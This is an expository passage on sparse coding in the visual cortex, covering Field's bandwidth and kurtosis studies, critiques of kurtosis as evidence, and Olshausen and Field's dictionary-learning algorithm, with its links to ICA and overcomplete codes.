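4. Find the share of the total energy that comes from the most active 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the sensors.

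Field repeated this for bandwidths from 0.12 to 3.2 octaves. A high share for the top few percent means that a few sensors describe most of the picture, which is a form of population sparseness when measured on a single picture. But the sensors in a channel are copies of one filter in different places, so the share also depends on how that filter responds to many different patches, which is closer to lifetime sparseness. Field did not separate the two kinds of sparseness.

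The shares are easier to read against a baseline, which Field did not give. For Gaussian noise with equal variance in every channel, the squared envelope has an exponential distribution, and the most active fraction p of the sensors carries a share

$$p\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

of the energy. That is 5.6 percent for the top 1 percent of sensors and 52 percent for the top 20 percent. It is the same at every bandwidth, so a code that does better at one bandwidth than another has found some structure that the noise lacks.

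### Dots, gratings and natural scenes

Field first tried the method on the two artificial pictures described earlier, the random dots and the ten gratings. Neither has a 1/f spectrum, so the channels do not receive equal energy, but the pictures show how the method works.

For the dots, the most active sensors carried a larger share of the energy as the bandwidth grew. Broadband sensors are small, so each dot activates only a few of them, while a large sensor takes in several dots and the blank space between. At a bandwidth of 1 octave, the top 1 percent of sensors already carried about 20 percent of the energy and the top 2 percent about 35 percent. For the gratings, the narrowest bandwidths concentrated the energy most. A narrow channel responds to one grating while most other channels stay silent, whereas a broad channel responds to several gratings across the whole picture.

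In five of the six natural scenes, energy was most concentrated at intermediate bandwidths, from 0.5 to 1.5 octaves. The sixth was a possible exception. The most active sensors also responded most strongly, relative to the average sensor, at about 1 octave. Field read this result as a measure of signal relative to noise, because real neurons vary in their responses to the same stimulus. If a few cells respond well above the average, noise is less likely to obscure their responses.

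He then held the frequency bandwidth at 1.2 octaves and varied the orientation bandwidth, which had a small effect. The best codes had an orientation bandwidth 0.5 to 1 times the frequency bandwidth, which corresponds to receptive fields somewhat longer than they are wide.

Both results agree with recordings from simple cells. The cells' frequency bandwidths cluster in the same region, and the ratio of their orientation bandwidth to their frequency bandwidth averages about 0.6, compared with the roughly 0.8 Field found in his pictures. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the range of bandwidths is so wide that it would include many possible visual systems. A filter with a lower limit of 4 cycles per degree extends to 5.7 if its bandwidth is 0.5 octaves, and to 11.3 if its bandwidth is 1.5 octaves.

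The upper end of the range is also less certain than the lower. To avoid errors at the edges of the picture, Field used only channels with peaks between 24 and 128 cycles per picture. This span of 2.4 octaves is narrower than the bandwidth of his broadest filters. Part of the fall in performance above 1 octave also came from the shape of the Gabor function.

### Log-Gabor functions

A Gabor filter's frequency response is a Gaussian on a linear frequency axis. Suppose it peaks at 8 cycles per degree and falls to half height at 4 and 12, a bandwidth of about 1.6 octaves. At 0.5 cycles per degree, its response is still about 9 percent of its peak. In a 1/f picture, the amplitude at 0.5 is 16 times the amplitude at 8, so the component at 0.5 affects the filter about 1.4 times as strongly as the component at 8. Every broad Gabor filter has this problem, so filters that ought to describe different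 things all respond to the same coarse variations in brightness.

Field's remedy was what he called the log-Gabor function, which is a Gaussian on a logarithmic frequency axis:

$$G(f) = \exp\left(-\frac{[\log(f/f_0)]^2}{2[\log(\sigma/f_0)]^2}\right)$$

Here f₀ is the peak frequency, and the ratio of σ to f₀ sets the bandwidth. The response is the same at f₀/2 and 2f₀, and it falls to zero as f approaches zero. A log-Gabor filter with the same peak and bandwidth as the Gabor filter above passes almost nothing at 0.5 cycles per degree.

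On the six natural scenes, Gabor and log-Gabor functions did about equally well at bandwidths up to 1 octave. Above that, log-Gabor codes put more of the energy into the most active sensors. So broad bandwidths hurt performance less than the Gabor results alone suggest.

Some biological evidence also supported the log-Gabor function. Hawken and Parker had reported in 1987 that Gabor functions fit the tuning curves of monkey V1 cells imperfectly, mainly because the curves are closer to symmetrical on a logarithmic axis. Field did not claim that the log-Gabor was the best description of the cells (Hawken and Parker preferred a weighted sum of Gaussians) or the best possible code for images.

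### Moving redundancy without removing it

Barlow (1961) had proposed that sensory relays reduce redundancy. Field concluded that his own code clearly does not. It has as many sensors as the picture has pixels and carries the same information, so the total redundancy is unchanged.

The code moves redundancy from the relations between pixels into the individual coefficients. In the picture made of ten gratings, the pixel values are spread fairly evenly, so there is little first-order redundancy, and almost all of the redundancy lies in the relations between pixels. After a Fourier transform, an observer could guess "zero" for any coefficient without knowing the others and would almost always be right.

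Field argued that Gabor-like filters with a bandwidth of about 1 octave partly convert the higher-order redundancy in natural scenes, including pairwise correlations, into first-order redundancy. In his account, the most efficient code is therefore the one with the most redundant first-order statistics.

On this account, simple cells only make it possible for later neurons to reduce redundancy. If those neurons respond only to the very active sensors, for instance because they have a threshold, they can ignore the rest. Unlike in principal components analysis, no sensor can be dropped permanently, because different sensors are active for different pictures.

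This departs from Barlow's proposal more than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Field wrote that his results support Barlow's theory that vision aims at minimal redundancy. In the discussion, he wrote that they can support it only indirectly, because the model's simple cells represent information with no less redundancy than the pixels do. The discussion is more accurate, because Field assumed a later stage that would remove the redundancy but did not model it. By 2001, Barlow had moved towards Field's position.

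Field was also reluctant to call the sensors feature detectors. His calculation did not depend on which objects or events matter to an animal. Sensors tuned like cortical cells are the most likely to give either a large response or none, but this is because of how images vary and not, as with Barlow's password detectors, because the patterns are useful.

### Field's own caveats

Field called his sample of six pictures extremely small and said it could not prove anything. He had made no effort to ensure that the scenes were typical. He wanted to show that it was possible to relate the behaviour of cortical cells to the statistics of the environment. In 1994 he returned to the question with 55 calibrated scenes.

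Field also searched only two families of filters, Gabor and log-Gabor. He could find the best bandwidth within each family, but another kind of filter might do better and might also describe the cells better. The match with V1 is therefore weaker evidence than if the filters had been free to take any shape.

Several facts about real cells did not fit the model neatly:

- Bandwidths differ widely from cell to cell, whereas each of Field's codes used a single bandwidth. He thought the variety might even help, by offering more potential matches to the image.
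- Cells tuned to higher frequencies have somewhat narrower bandwidths in octaves on average. The model used a constant bandwidth and had no explanation for the trend.
- The optics of the eye weaken high frequencies, which upsets the equal division of energy between channels. Field expected this to lower the signal in the high-frequency channels without much changing the best bandwidth.
- A brain may use more sensors than the image strictly requires, as insurance against noise. Field's fixed total excluded this, although he saw nothing harmful in it. Given the size of V1, the exclusion is a large one.

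### Who connected sparseness to natural scenes?

Graham, who is writing a book on sparseness with Field, credits Barlow with introducing the idea in 1972 but writes that Barlow did not connect it to the nature of the inputs. In Graham's account, Field first made that connection in his 1987 paper.

Some of the ideas in Field's 1987 paper already appear in Barlow's earlier work. The third of Barlow's 1972 dogmas, as given on Information Philosopher's page, ties trigger features to redundant patterns in the input. Field quoted a 1983 chapter in which Barlow described natural vision as representing scenes by the activity of "a sparse selection of reliable and nonredundant" elements. He also cited a 1979 chapter by Barlow for the observation that dots and gratings call for different codes. Sejnowski credits the 1983 chapter with the hypothesis that simple cells are a sparse and efficient representation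 of natural scenes, though nobody could confirm this at the time.

Sakitt and Barlow (1982) had also modelled V1. In *A model for the economical encoding of the visual image*, they proposed that the cortex uses the fewest channels mathematically necessary, and Field wrote that his own model had much the same general theme. But Sakitt and Barlow derived their 16 channels from the sampling theorem, which gives the number of samples needed to represent a signal of limited bandwidth. Field put photographs through competing codes, using a computer lent to him by Barlow and Graeme Mitchison, and measured which code concentrated the energy best.

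Graham also dates Field's use of the term "sparseness" to this paper. In it, Field wrote mainly about efficient codes and first-order redundancy. He described the log-Gabor code as "more compact", but in 1994 he used "compact" for the kind of code he was arguing against.

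## Why did Field say in 1994 that the goal is a sparse code?

By the early 1990s, a popular theory held that the visual system compresses its input. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field argued that compression could not explain the receptive fields of V1. He contrasted two ways of exploiting redundancy. A compact code uses fewer units than the input has dimensions and minimizes the root-mean-square error of the reconstruction. A sparse-distributed code does not reduce the number of units. All its units are equally likely to respond over the whole class of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any single image.

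### Principal components as a model of vision

Principal components analysis produces a compact code. For any fixed number of units, no other linear code reconstructs the input with a lower mean squared error. The method suits natural images because a few coarse patterns account for most of the variation in brightness.

Compact coding also had a plausible biological mechanism, because principal components analysis needs only the correlations between pairs of signals, and a Hebb rule learns from these. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, cite models of this kind by Linsker, by Sanger, and by Hancock and colleagues. According to Field, several papers had suggested that the best compact code for natural scenes would have units much like those in the retina and V1.

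Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes. The components were not localised, and the vast majority looked like no known cortical receptive field. The first few seemed oriented, but only because each was a mixture of a few low spatial frequencies, and a picture rebuilt from those few alone is blurry. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that researchers who got closer to V1 receptive fields using only correlations had to add constraints, such as requiring each filter to cover a small area.

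The failure has a mathematical reason. If the statistics of images are the same at every position, the gratings of the Fourier transform are a valid set of principal components, and each grating covers the whole image. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field report that 1/f noise, which has the amplitude spectrum of natural images but random phases, gives components that look identical to those of natural scenes. The components therefore cannot depend on edges or anything else that distinguishes a scene from such noise.

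### A case where principal components fail

Graham describes a well-known figure in Field's 1994 paper. The data in the figure lie along two slanting lines, and the principal axes match neither line.

Suppose each picture has two pixels and is a multiple s of either the pattern (2, 1) or the pattern (1, 2), with the two equally common. Let s be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The pictures then lie on two lines about 37 degrees apart, and their covariance matrix is

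$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal axes of this matrix run along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 4.5 and 0.5. In terms of these axes, the two patterns are

$$(2,1) = 1.5\,(1,1) + 0.5\,(1,-1)$$

$$(1,2) = 1.5\,(1,1) - 0.5\,(1,-1)$$

Every picture except a blank one needs two nonzero coefficients. With axes along the lines themselves, every picture needs only one.

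A compact code would drop the second principal axis and keep 90 percent of the variance with a single unit. But it would then reconstruct both patterns as (1.5, 1.5), because the missing 10 percent contained all the information about which pattern was present.

The two codes differ in kurtosis. The principal coefficients are 1.5s and plus or minus 0.5s, both of which are Gaussian, so each has a kurtosis of 3. A coefficient for one of the lines equals s half the time and 0 otherwise. Its fourth moment is 1.5 and its variance is 0.5, so its kurtosis is 6. Although the principal coefficients are uncorrelated, they are far from independent, because the second is always a third the size of the first.

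A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the two lines would have the same principal axes. These axes would suit the cloud, because the coefficients would be independent and no other axes would give a higher kurtosis. Principal components analysis uses only variances and correlations, so it cannot distinguish the cloud from the two lines.

Because the better axes are not perpendicular, a unit's receptive field, meaning the weights that drive it, can differ from the pattern it contributes to the reconstruction. For a picture with pixel values x and y, the coefficient of the pattern (2, 1) is (2x − y)/3. Both pixels of the pattern are positive, but the unit needs a negative weight on the second pixel to output zero when the picture is (1, 2).

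### The 55 scenes

The example assumes the structure that makes a sparse code possible. To test whether natural images have this structure, Field measured the kurtosis of responses to 55 calibrated natural scenes. He proposed kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code and used it in place of the energy shares he had used in 1987.

Kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. The best codes resembled wavelet transforms, which represent an image with copies of one local pattern at many positions and sizes. Field thus reached much the same conclusion as in his 1987 study, using a larger sample and a different measure.

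However, the measure fits only part of Field's definition. It is close to lifetime sparseness, but the definition also includes a low probability of response to any single image, which concerns population sparseness.

### Why phase matters

Field proposed that the structure that allows sparse coding lies in a picture's phase spectrum, the phases of the gratings that make up the picture. Correlations between pairs of pixels contain no information about these phases.

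The sum of fifty gratings of different frequencies, each with an amplitude of 1, shows how much phase can matter. Its root-mean-square value is 5 whatever the phases. If all the gratings peak at the same point, the sum reaches 50 there and they largely cancel elsewhere. If the phases are random, the sum rarely goes far beyond 15. The two signals have the same power spectrum, but only the first has one very large value and many small ones.

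In natural images such alignment occurs at edges. Olshausen and Field point out that the gratings in a sharp edge are in phase at the edge, and that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture this. They don't capture orientation either, because describing a line takes at least three points. To demonstrate this, Olshausen and Field synthesised two images from the statistics of an image of squiggly lines. The first matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and had no oriented lines. The second matched the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks, and reproduced the local lines.

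Phase may also explain why a bandwidth of one or two octaves works best. In a perfectly straight edge, the phases of all frequencies align. Natural edges are curved and irregular at many scales, so each component aligns only with others of similar frequency. A filter with a very broad band combines components whose phases don't align, while one with a very narrow band covers a large area, where it picks up other structure besides the edge. Olshausen and Field credit a 1993 chapter by Field with showing that filters of roughly 1 to 2 octaves capture this partial alignment best.

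### Scenes as sums of local functions

Field went on to suggest that, to a first approximation, a natural scene is a sum of self-similar local functions. He called this the inverse of a wavelet, since a wavelet transform breaks a picture down into such functions. If g is one local pattern, the idea is roughly

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\, g\left(\frac{x-x_i}{s_i},\,\frac{y-y_i}{s_i}\right)$$

where each copy has its own position, size s and strength a, and may also be rotated. "Self-similar" means that the large and small copies have the same shape.

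Self-similarity can account for the 1/f spectrum if the copies contribute equal energy in each octave, but it cannot account for sparseness. If many copies overlap at every point, their sum approaches Gaussian noise, which no linear code can represent sparsely. So the suggestion also requires that only a few copies be strong in any one place.

The description is only approximate, because real objects hide one another instead of adding their light. Simoncelli and Olshausen give this as a reason why no linear code makes its responses fully independent. They show that when one filter responds strongly, the responses of another vary more widely, even if the two are uncorrelated.

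### What a brain would gain from a sparse code

Field's paper also discusses why sensory systems might have evolved towards sparse codes. Ten years later, Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, listed four possible advantages:

- Associative memories can store more patterns.
- The structure of natural signals becomes explicit.
- Later stages of processing can read the code more easily.
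- The brain saves energy.

In the two-pixel example, a later neuron can detect the pattern (2, 1) by checking whether one coefficient is nonzero. If the code used the principal axes instead, the neuron would have to check whether the two coefficients have the same sign, as they do for (2, 1), or opposite signs, as they do for (1, 2). A neuron that only applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two coefficients cannot make that comparison.

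The same advantage appears in learning. Graham and Field compare a brain that represents each object with one neuron to a brain that uses the relative activity of 100 neurons. To learn that two objects tend to occur together, the first brain can apply a simple Hebb rule to a pair of neurons, while the second has to associate two complicated patterns of activity. But they add that strict sparse coding does not help an animal that has met an object only once to recognise it in different lighting or a different position, because that requires neurons that tolerate such changes.

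Graham and Field cite a calculation by Levy and Baxter to support the energy argument. If impulses use a lot of energy, a population of neurons transmits the most information per unit of energy when between 2 and 16 percent of them are firing.

These advantages do not apply equally to V1. The memory argument applies only to signals used to address a memory. Low activity of any kind saves energy, so the energy argument gives no reason to prefer a particular orientation or bandwidth. Making structure explicit is most closely tied to Field's measurements, because it depends on matching the units to the patterns that occur in scenes.

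### Does high kurtosis reveal a goal?

Field found that V1-like filters have very kurtotic responses to natural scenes, and argued from this that V1 has these filters because they make the code sparse. The main objection is that high kurtosis may be due more to the images than to the filters.

Contrast varies from place to place in a photograph. A patch of sky has almost none, while a patch of foliage has a lot. Suppose a filter's responses are Gaussian within each patch, with a variance of 1 in half of the patches and 9 in the other half. The overall variance is 5. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so the kurtosis is

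$$k = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(3\cdot 1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3\cdot 9^2)}{5^2} = \frac{123}{25} \approx 4.9$$

The filter has not picked out any edge or line, yet the kurtosis of its output is well above 3. Any variation in local variance raises the kurtosis. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, found that mixtures of this kind, with a continuous range of variances, accurately describe the heavy tails of wavelet coefficients.

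In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek found that almost any local linear filter that ignores uniform brightness, including the centre-surround filters typical of the retina, gives outputs with nearly exponential tails. Even a 2×2-pixel filter did so when applied to their photographs of woods in New Jersey. A two-sided exponential distribution has a kurtosis of 6. When they subtracted the local mean from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation, the distribution became close to Gaussian. They compared this normalization to turning a volume knob during a recording of "The Blue Danube", whose loud and quiet passages also produce heavy tails.

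Such contrast variation raises lifetime sparseness without necessarily raising population sparseness. If all the units that cover a patch respond weakly to sky and strongly to foliage, they behave somewhat like code A in the first section, where each unit was rarely active but all were active together. This may partly explain why Gabor-like codes had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness in Willmore and Tolhurst's comparison.

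Another objection is that a visual system that maximised kurtosis would end up with the wrong filters. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado, in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, showed that an algorithm that searches natural images for filters with extreme kurtosis finds only high-pass filters, which respond mainly to the finest detail. These filters are combinations of the principal components with the least variance. The simplest high-pass filter takes the difference between two neighbouring pixels. It can have a higher kurtosis than filters shaped like simple cells, although it is especially vulnerable to noise. The kurtosis criterion gave Field sensible bandwidths partly because he was comparing codes made of wavelet-like filters, not searching for the single most kurtotic filter.

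High kurtosis does not show that a system was optimized for it, because it can also appear when a learning rule does not specifically reward it. A rule can reward any departure from a Gaussian distribution, whether the result is flatter or more sharply peaked. Training such a rule on natural images produces mostly Gabor-like filters and some that are spread out, with little orientation. Nearly all the filters of both kinds have highly kurtotic responses.

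The gain in independence can be small too. Independent component analysis is a family of methods, closely related to sparse coding, that look for axes along which the data are as independent as possible. On natural images, it produces edge-like filters. *Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) found that its extra gain over methods based on correlations alone was always less than 2 percent. For small patches, the best of those methods was principal components analysis. The goal of removing statistical dependence therefore does little, on its own, to explain why V1 would use edge filters.

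Field could accept part of this criticism, because his argument always depended on the structure of images. Graham and Field stress that sparse outputs from linear filters come from sparse structure in the data, and that sparse firing in real neurons is not direct evidence of an efficient code. The remaining dispute is over whether the relevant structure consists of edges and lines or mainly of changes in contrast.

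Field's finding that kurtosis depends on bandwidth holds up best against the objection. If contrast variation raised the kurtosis of every filter equally, there would be no peak at the bandwidths of cortical cells, but it may not affect all filters equally. For a given peak frequency, a narrow-band filter covers a larger area, so it averages over regions of high and low contrast, and its kurtosis should fall. Contrast variation could therefore explain why kurtosis is low at very narrow bandwidths. It does not obviously explain why kurtosis is also low at very broad bandwidths, because those filters cover the smallest areas. The fall at broad bandwidths is thus the better evidence for structure like the partial phase alignment of natural edges, although it was the less certain half of the 1987 result. A more direct test would divide each response by the local contrast and see whether the peak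 remains.

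## How can a sparse code be learned from images?

Field chose the shapes of his filters by hand and then measured how sparse their responses were. In 1996, Olshausen and Field instead had a computer adjust the shapes to balance two goals, preserving the image and keeping few of the code's units active. According to them, no earlier network trained on natural images had produced a full set of filters that were localised, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies.

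### The cost function

The model describes an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The patterns φᵢ form a dictionary that is the same for every image, while the coefficients aᵢ change from one image to the next. This formula does not require the patterns to be local, although Field had suggested in 1994 that a scene is roughly a sum of local functions.

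The algorithm looks for the dictionary and the coefficients that make the following cost as low as possible:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\left[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\right]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight. (The original formula has no one-half, which only changes the scale of λ, and it divides each coefficient by a constant before applying S.)

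Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar results with each. The first is the L1 penalty, and the other two also favour activity concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, the total penalty under log(1 + x²) is 1.61 for the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and 2.77 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

### How the coefficients settle

For each image, the algorithm first holds the dictionary fixed and lets the coefficients change until the cost stops falling:

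$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \lambda S'(a_i)$$

Here bᵢ is the sum over all pixels of φᵢ times the image, so it measures how well element i matches the image. Cᵢⱼ is the sum over all pixels of φᵢ times φⱼ, so it measures how much elements i and j overlap. S′ is the slope of the penalty, which pushes each coefficient towards zero.

The middle term makes overlapping elements inhibit each other. When one of two similar elements is active, the other receives less drive, because the first has accounted for some of the image structure that both match. Elements that do not overlap have no direct effect on each other.

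A dictionary of three elements for two-pixel images shows the effect. The elements are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, all of length 1. The image is (2, 2), the penalty is L1, and λ is 0.5. Either the first two elements or the diagonal alone could represent the image exactly. With the best coefficients for each choice, the costs are:

| Elements used | Coefficients | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
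|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Diagonal | 2.33 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

The diagonal gives a lower total of error and penalty, and adding the other elements to it would not reduce that total. With the diagonal's coefficient at 2.33, the remaining error is about (0.35, 0.35). Raising the coefficient of (1, 0) slightly above zero would lower the error term at a rate of 0.35 but raise the penalty at a rate of 0.5.

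Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of coefficients would reproduce the image exactly, including (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2.83) and (1, 1, 1.41). A small penalty on the sum of squares would select the last one, which uses every element.

The L1 penalty also distorts the coefficient it keeps. The diagonal needs a coefficient of 2.83 to reproduce the image but gets 2.33, so the reconstruction is (1.65, 1.65) instead of (2, 2). For a single element of length 1, the best coefficient is

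$$a = \begin{cases} b-\lambda & \text{if } b>\lambda \\ 0 & \text{if } |b|\le\lambda \\ b+\lambda & \text{if } b<-\lambda \end{cases}$$

This shrinkage is the same amount for strong and weak coefficients, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value. A coefficient of 2.83 loses 18 percent, and one of 0.6 loses 83 percent.

By contrast, the slope of the penalty log(1 + x²) falls toward zero for large coefficients, so the penalty shrinks them less. The slope is also zero at x = 0, so small coefficients become smaller but generally not exactly zero. Olshausen and Field used this penalty for natural scenes, so most of the "inactive" units in their main result had coefficients that were only close to zero.

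### Learning the dictionary

Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm changes each element slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\left\langle a_i\,(I-\hat{I})\right\rangle$$

Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over many images. Each element moves towards the residual, the difference between the image and its reconstruction, in proportion to its own coefficient. Olshausen and Field described this as Hebbian learning on the residual.

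Suppose the image in the example is (2.1, 1.9) instead of (2, 2). The diagonal element again settles at 2.33, the other two are inactive, and the error is about (0.45, 0.25). With η = 0.1, one update turns the diagonal from 45 degrees to 43.3 degrees, towards the image at 42.1 degrees. Elements therefore drift towards patterns that recur in the images where they are active.

The update also makes the diagonal longer. An element twice as long needs a coefficient half as large, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The elements would therefore grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each element so that all the coefficients had the same variance.

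A network could in principle deliver the signals each step needs to the right place, but the residual would be hard for a brain to compute. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012) pointed out in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* that the brain would need a faithful copy of the stimulus to compare with the reconstruction, and they found it hard to imagine where that copy would come from.

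### Tests on artificial images

Olshausen and Field first gave the algorithm artificial images whose components they knew. In the first set, pixels varied independently and most values were near zero. Images in the second set combined a few gratings, and those in the third combined a few overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered single pixels from the first set, gratings from the second and Gabor functions from the third.

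These tests are a control for the main experiment. They show that the method does not turn every input into Gabor functions, so any it learns from photographs must reflect something in the photographs or their preparation. They also show that the method can recover components that are not perpendicular.

### Training on natural scenes

The main experiment used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before training, Olshausen and Field whitened them, meaning that they made the amplitude roughly equal at all frequencies. In an unfiltered scene with a 1/f spectrum, a grating with 2 cycles per picture has on average 2,500 times the power of one with 100 cycles, so the squared error depends mainly on coarse variations in brightness. The filter was

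$$R(f) = f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}$$

with f₀ equal to 200 cycles per picture. The factor f cancels the 1/f fall in amplitude. The exponential factor then removes the finest detail, leaving 94 percent of the amplitude at 100 cycles, 37 percent at 200 and 7 percent at 256. A square grid of pixels can hold finer gratings along its diagonals than along its sides, and the cut-off keeps this from affecting the result.

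Willmore and colleagues note that this filter is not a good model of the retina. Retinal cells do not flatten the spectrum this way, and their responses fall off more gradually at high frequencies.

The algorithm trained 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, a standard numerical method lowered the objective function until its value was changing by less than 1 percent. The elements started as random patterns, and the algorithm updated them after every 100 patches. They became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

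The learned elements were oriented, and all but some low-frequency ones were confined to a small part of the patch. Together they covered the available positions, orientations and scales. Their frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, and their ratio of length to width was 1.3. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar to the figures they gave for simple cells, about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2. Later comparisons with measured cells found clearer mismatches.

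These figures describe the elements, but physiologists measure receptive fields, so Olshausen and Field presented single spots at every position to the trained network and recorded each coefficient. The receptive fields resembled the elements but were somewhat smaller, because the penalty makes each unit more selective.

They also compared the learned dictionary with the random patterns it started from, using the same penalty:

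| | Random patterns | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 7.0 | 20 |
| Entropy per coefficient | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits |

The reconstruction error was 10 percent of the image variance. The random patterns show that the penalty can produce heavy tails with almost any dictionary, so the rise from 7 to 20 is the evidence for the learned dictionary. That rise may still come partly from variation in contrast, because a localised element covers a smaller area than a random pattern.

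Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. This conclusion depends on the linear model and on how the images were prepared, and it does not rule out other goals. Willmore and colleagues obtained localised, oriented filters from a network whose learning rule did not use reconstruction error. The network combined a Hebbian rule with contrast normalisation, which divides each neuron's response by a measure of the whole population's activity.

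*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) credits Olshausen and Field with introducing dictionary learning, which later became a general tool for processing images. It also cautions that finding Gabor-like patterns is not strong evidence that the model matches biological processes.

### The Bayesian interpretation

George Harpur pointed out that the cost function can be read as a statement about probability. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked out the consequences. Suppose that an image arises in three steps. Nature draws each coefficient independently from a prior distribution proportional to exp(−βS(a)), adds up the elements with these weights, and then adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative logarithm of the joint probability of the image and its coefficients is then

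$$-\log P(I,a\mid\phi) = \frac{E}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\beta$$

Minimising the cost therefore finds the most probable coefficients for the image. The L1 penalty corresponds to a two-sided exponential prior, and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Under this interpretation, the weight λ should be higher when the images are noisier or when the coefficients cluster more tightly around zero.

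On this reading, the best dictionary is the one that makes the training images most probable. Calculating the probability of an image means adding up the contributions of every possible set of coefficients, which is impractical, so the 1996 algorithm uses only the most probable set. This is a reasonable approximation when the noise is low and the probability has one smooth peak.

The elements grow because of the approximation. A calculation that allowed for uncertainty in the coefficients would penalize long elements, because an error in a coefficient matters more when its element is longer. The 1996 algorithm has no such penalty, and Olshausen called its fixed lengths "rather ad hoc by comparison". He also warned that an algorithm using the approximation to learn the shape of the prior might drift towards a flat prior, which imposes no penalty on the coefficients and allows perfect reconstruction.

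### Independent component analysis

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski found similar filters by seeking statistically independent outputs instead of sparse ones. Their method, a form of independent component analysis, uses as many filters as there are inputs. If W is the matrix of filters, the outputs for an image I are u = WI, and the dictionary is the inverse of W. The algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the results. Under suitable conditions, this makes the outputs independent.

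Olshausen showed that this is the same problem as his own in a special case. The dictionary must be square and invertible, and there must be no noise. Each image then has exactly one set of coefficients, so there is no need to add up alternatives, and the reconstruction is always perfect. The logarithm of the probability of an image becomes

$$\log P(I\mid\phi) = -\beta\sum_i S(u_i) + \log|\det W| + \text{constant}$$

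The first term favours sparse outputs. The second prevents all the filters from shrinking to zero, because the determinant would then be zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Maximising this expression gives Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule exactly when their S-shaped function is the cumulative distribution of the prior.

In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (1997), Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves. They compared these filters, the independent components, with principal components and with whitening filters, each of which responds to a single pixel and its surroundings. All three sets of filters remove correlations. The mean kurtosis of their outputs, with 3 subtracted, was 10.04 for the independent components, 3.74 for the principal components and 4.5 for the whitening filters.

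Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were localised and oriented, but they were mainly tuned to high frequencies, and the corresponding dictionary elements were spread across the patch. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they got localised elements at several scales, much like his. Some of the apparent difference between the methods therefore came from how the images were prepared.

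Bell and Sejnowski's result is not fully independent of the sparseness hypothesis. As they acknowledged, using their S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the components have heavy tails. The two methods have different goals but rely on a similar assumption about what natural images contain.

### More elements than dimensions

Independent component analysis in this form cannot use more elements than the input has dimensions, because W would have no inverse. Olshausen and Field's cost function has no such limit. A dictionary with more elements than input dimensions is called overcomplete, and they examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Their 192-element dictionary from 1996 may already have been mildly overcomplete. Each patch had 256 pixels, but only about half of the frequencies that the pixel grid can represent are below 200 cycles per picture,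 so only roughly 120 dimensions had much power.

This case is of interest partly because V1 has far more neurons than incoming fibres. According to *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023), a patch of macaque V1 with about 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons receives fibres from about 30 neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and V1.

Overcompleteness makes the code non-linear, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum. With the three-element dictionary and λ again at 0.5, the image (2, 0) activates only the element (1, 0), and the image (0, 2) activates only (0, 1), each with a coefficient of 1.5. The sum of the two images, (2, 2), activates only the diagonal element, which neither image activates alone. A linear code would instead activate both (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 1.5.

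Olshausen and Field proposed that this effect could explain the weak non-linearities of real simple cells and that it predicts how cells should interact when an animal views natural images. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell later simulated a sparse-coding network that reproduced several such effects, including changes in a cell's response caused by stimuli outside its receptive field.

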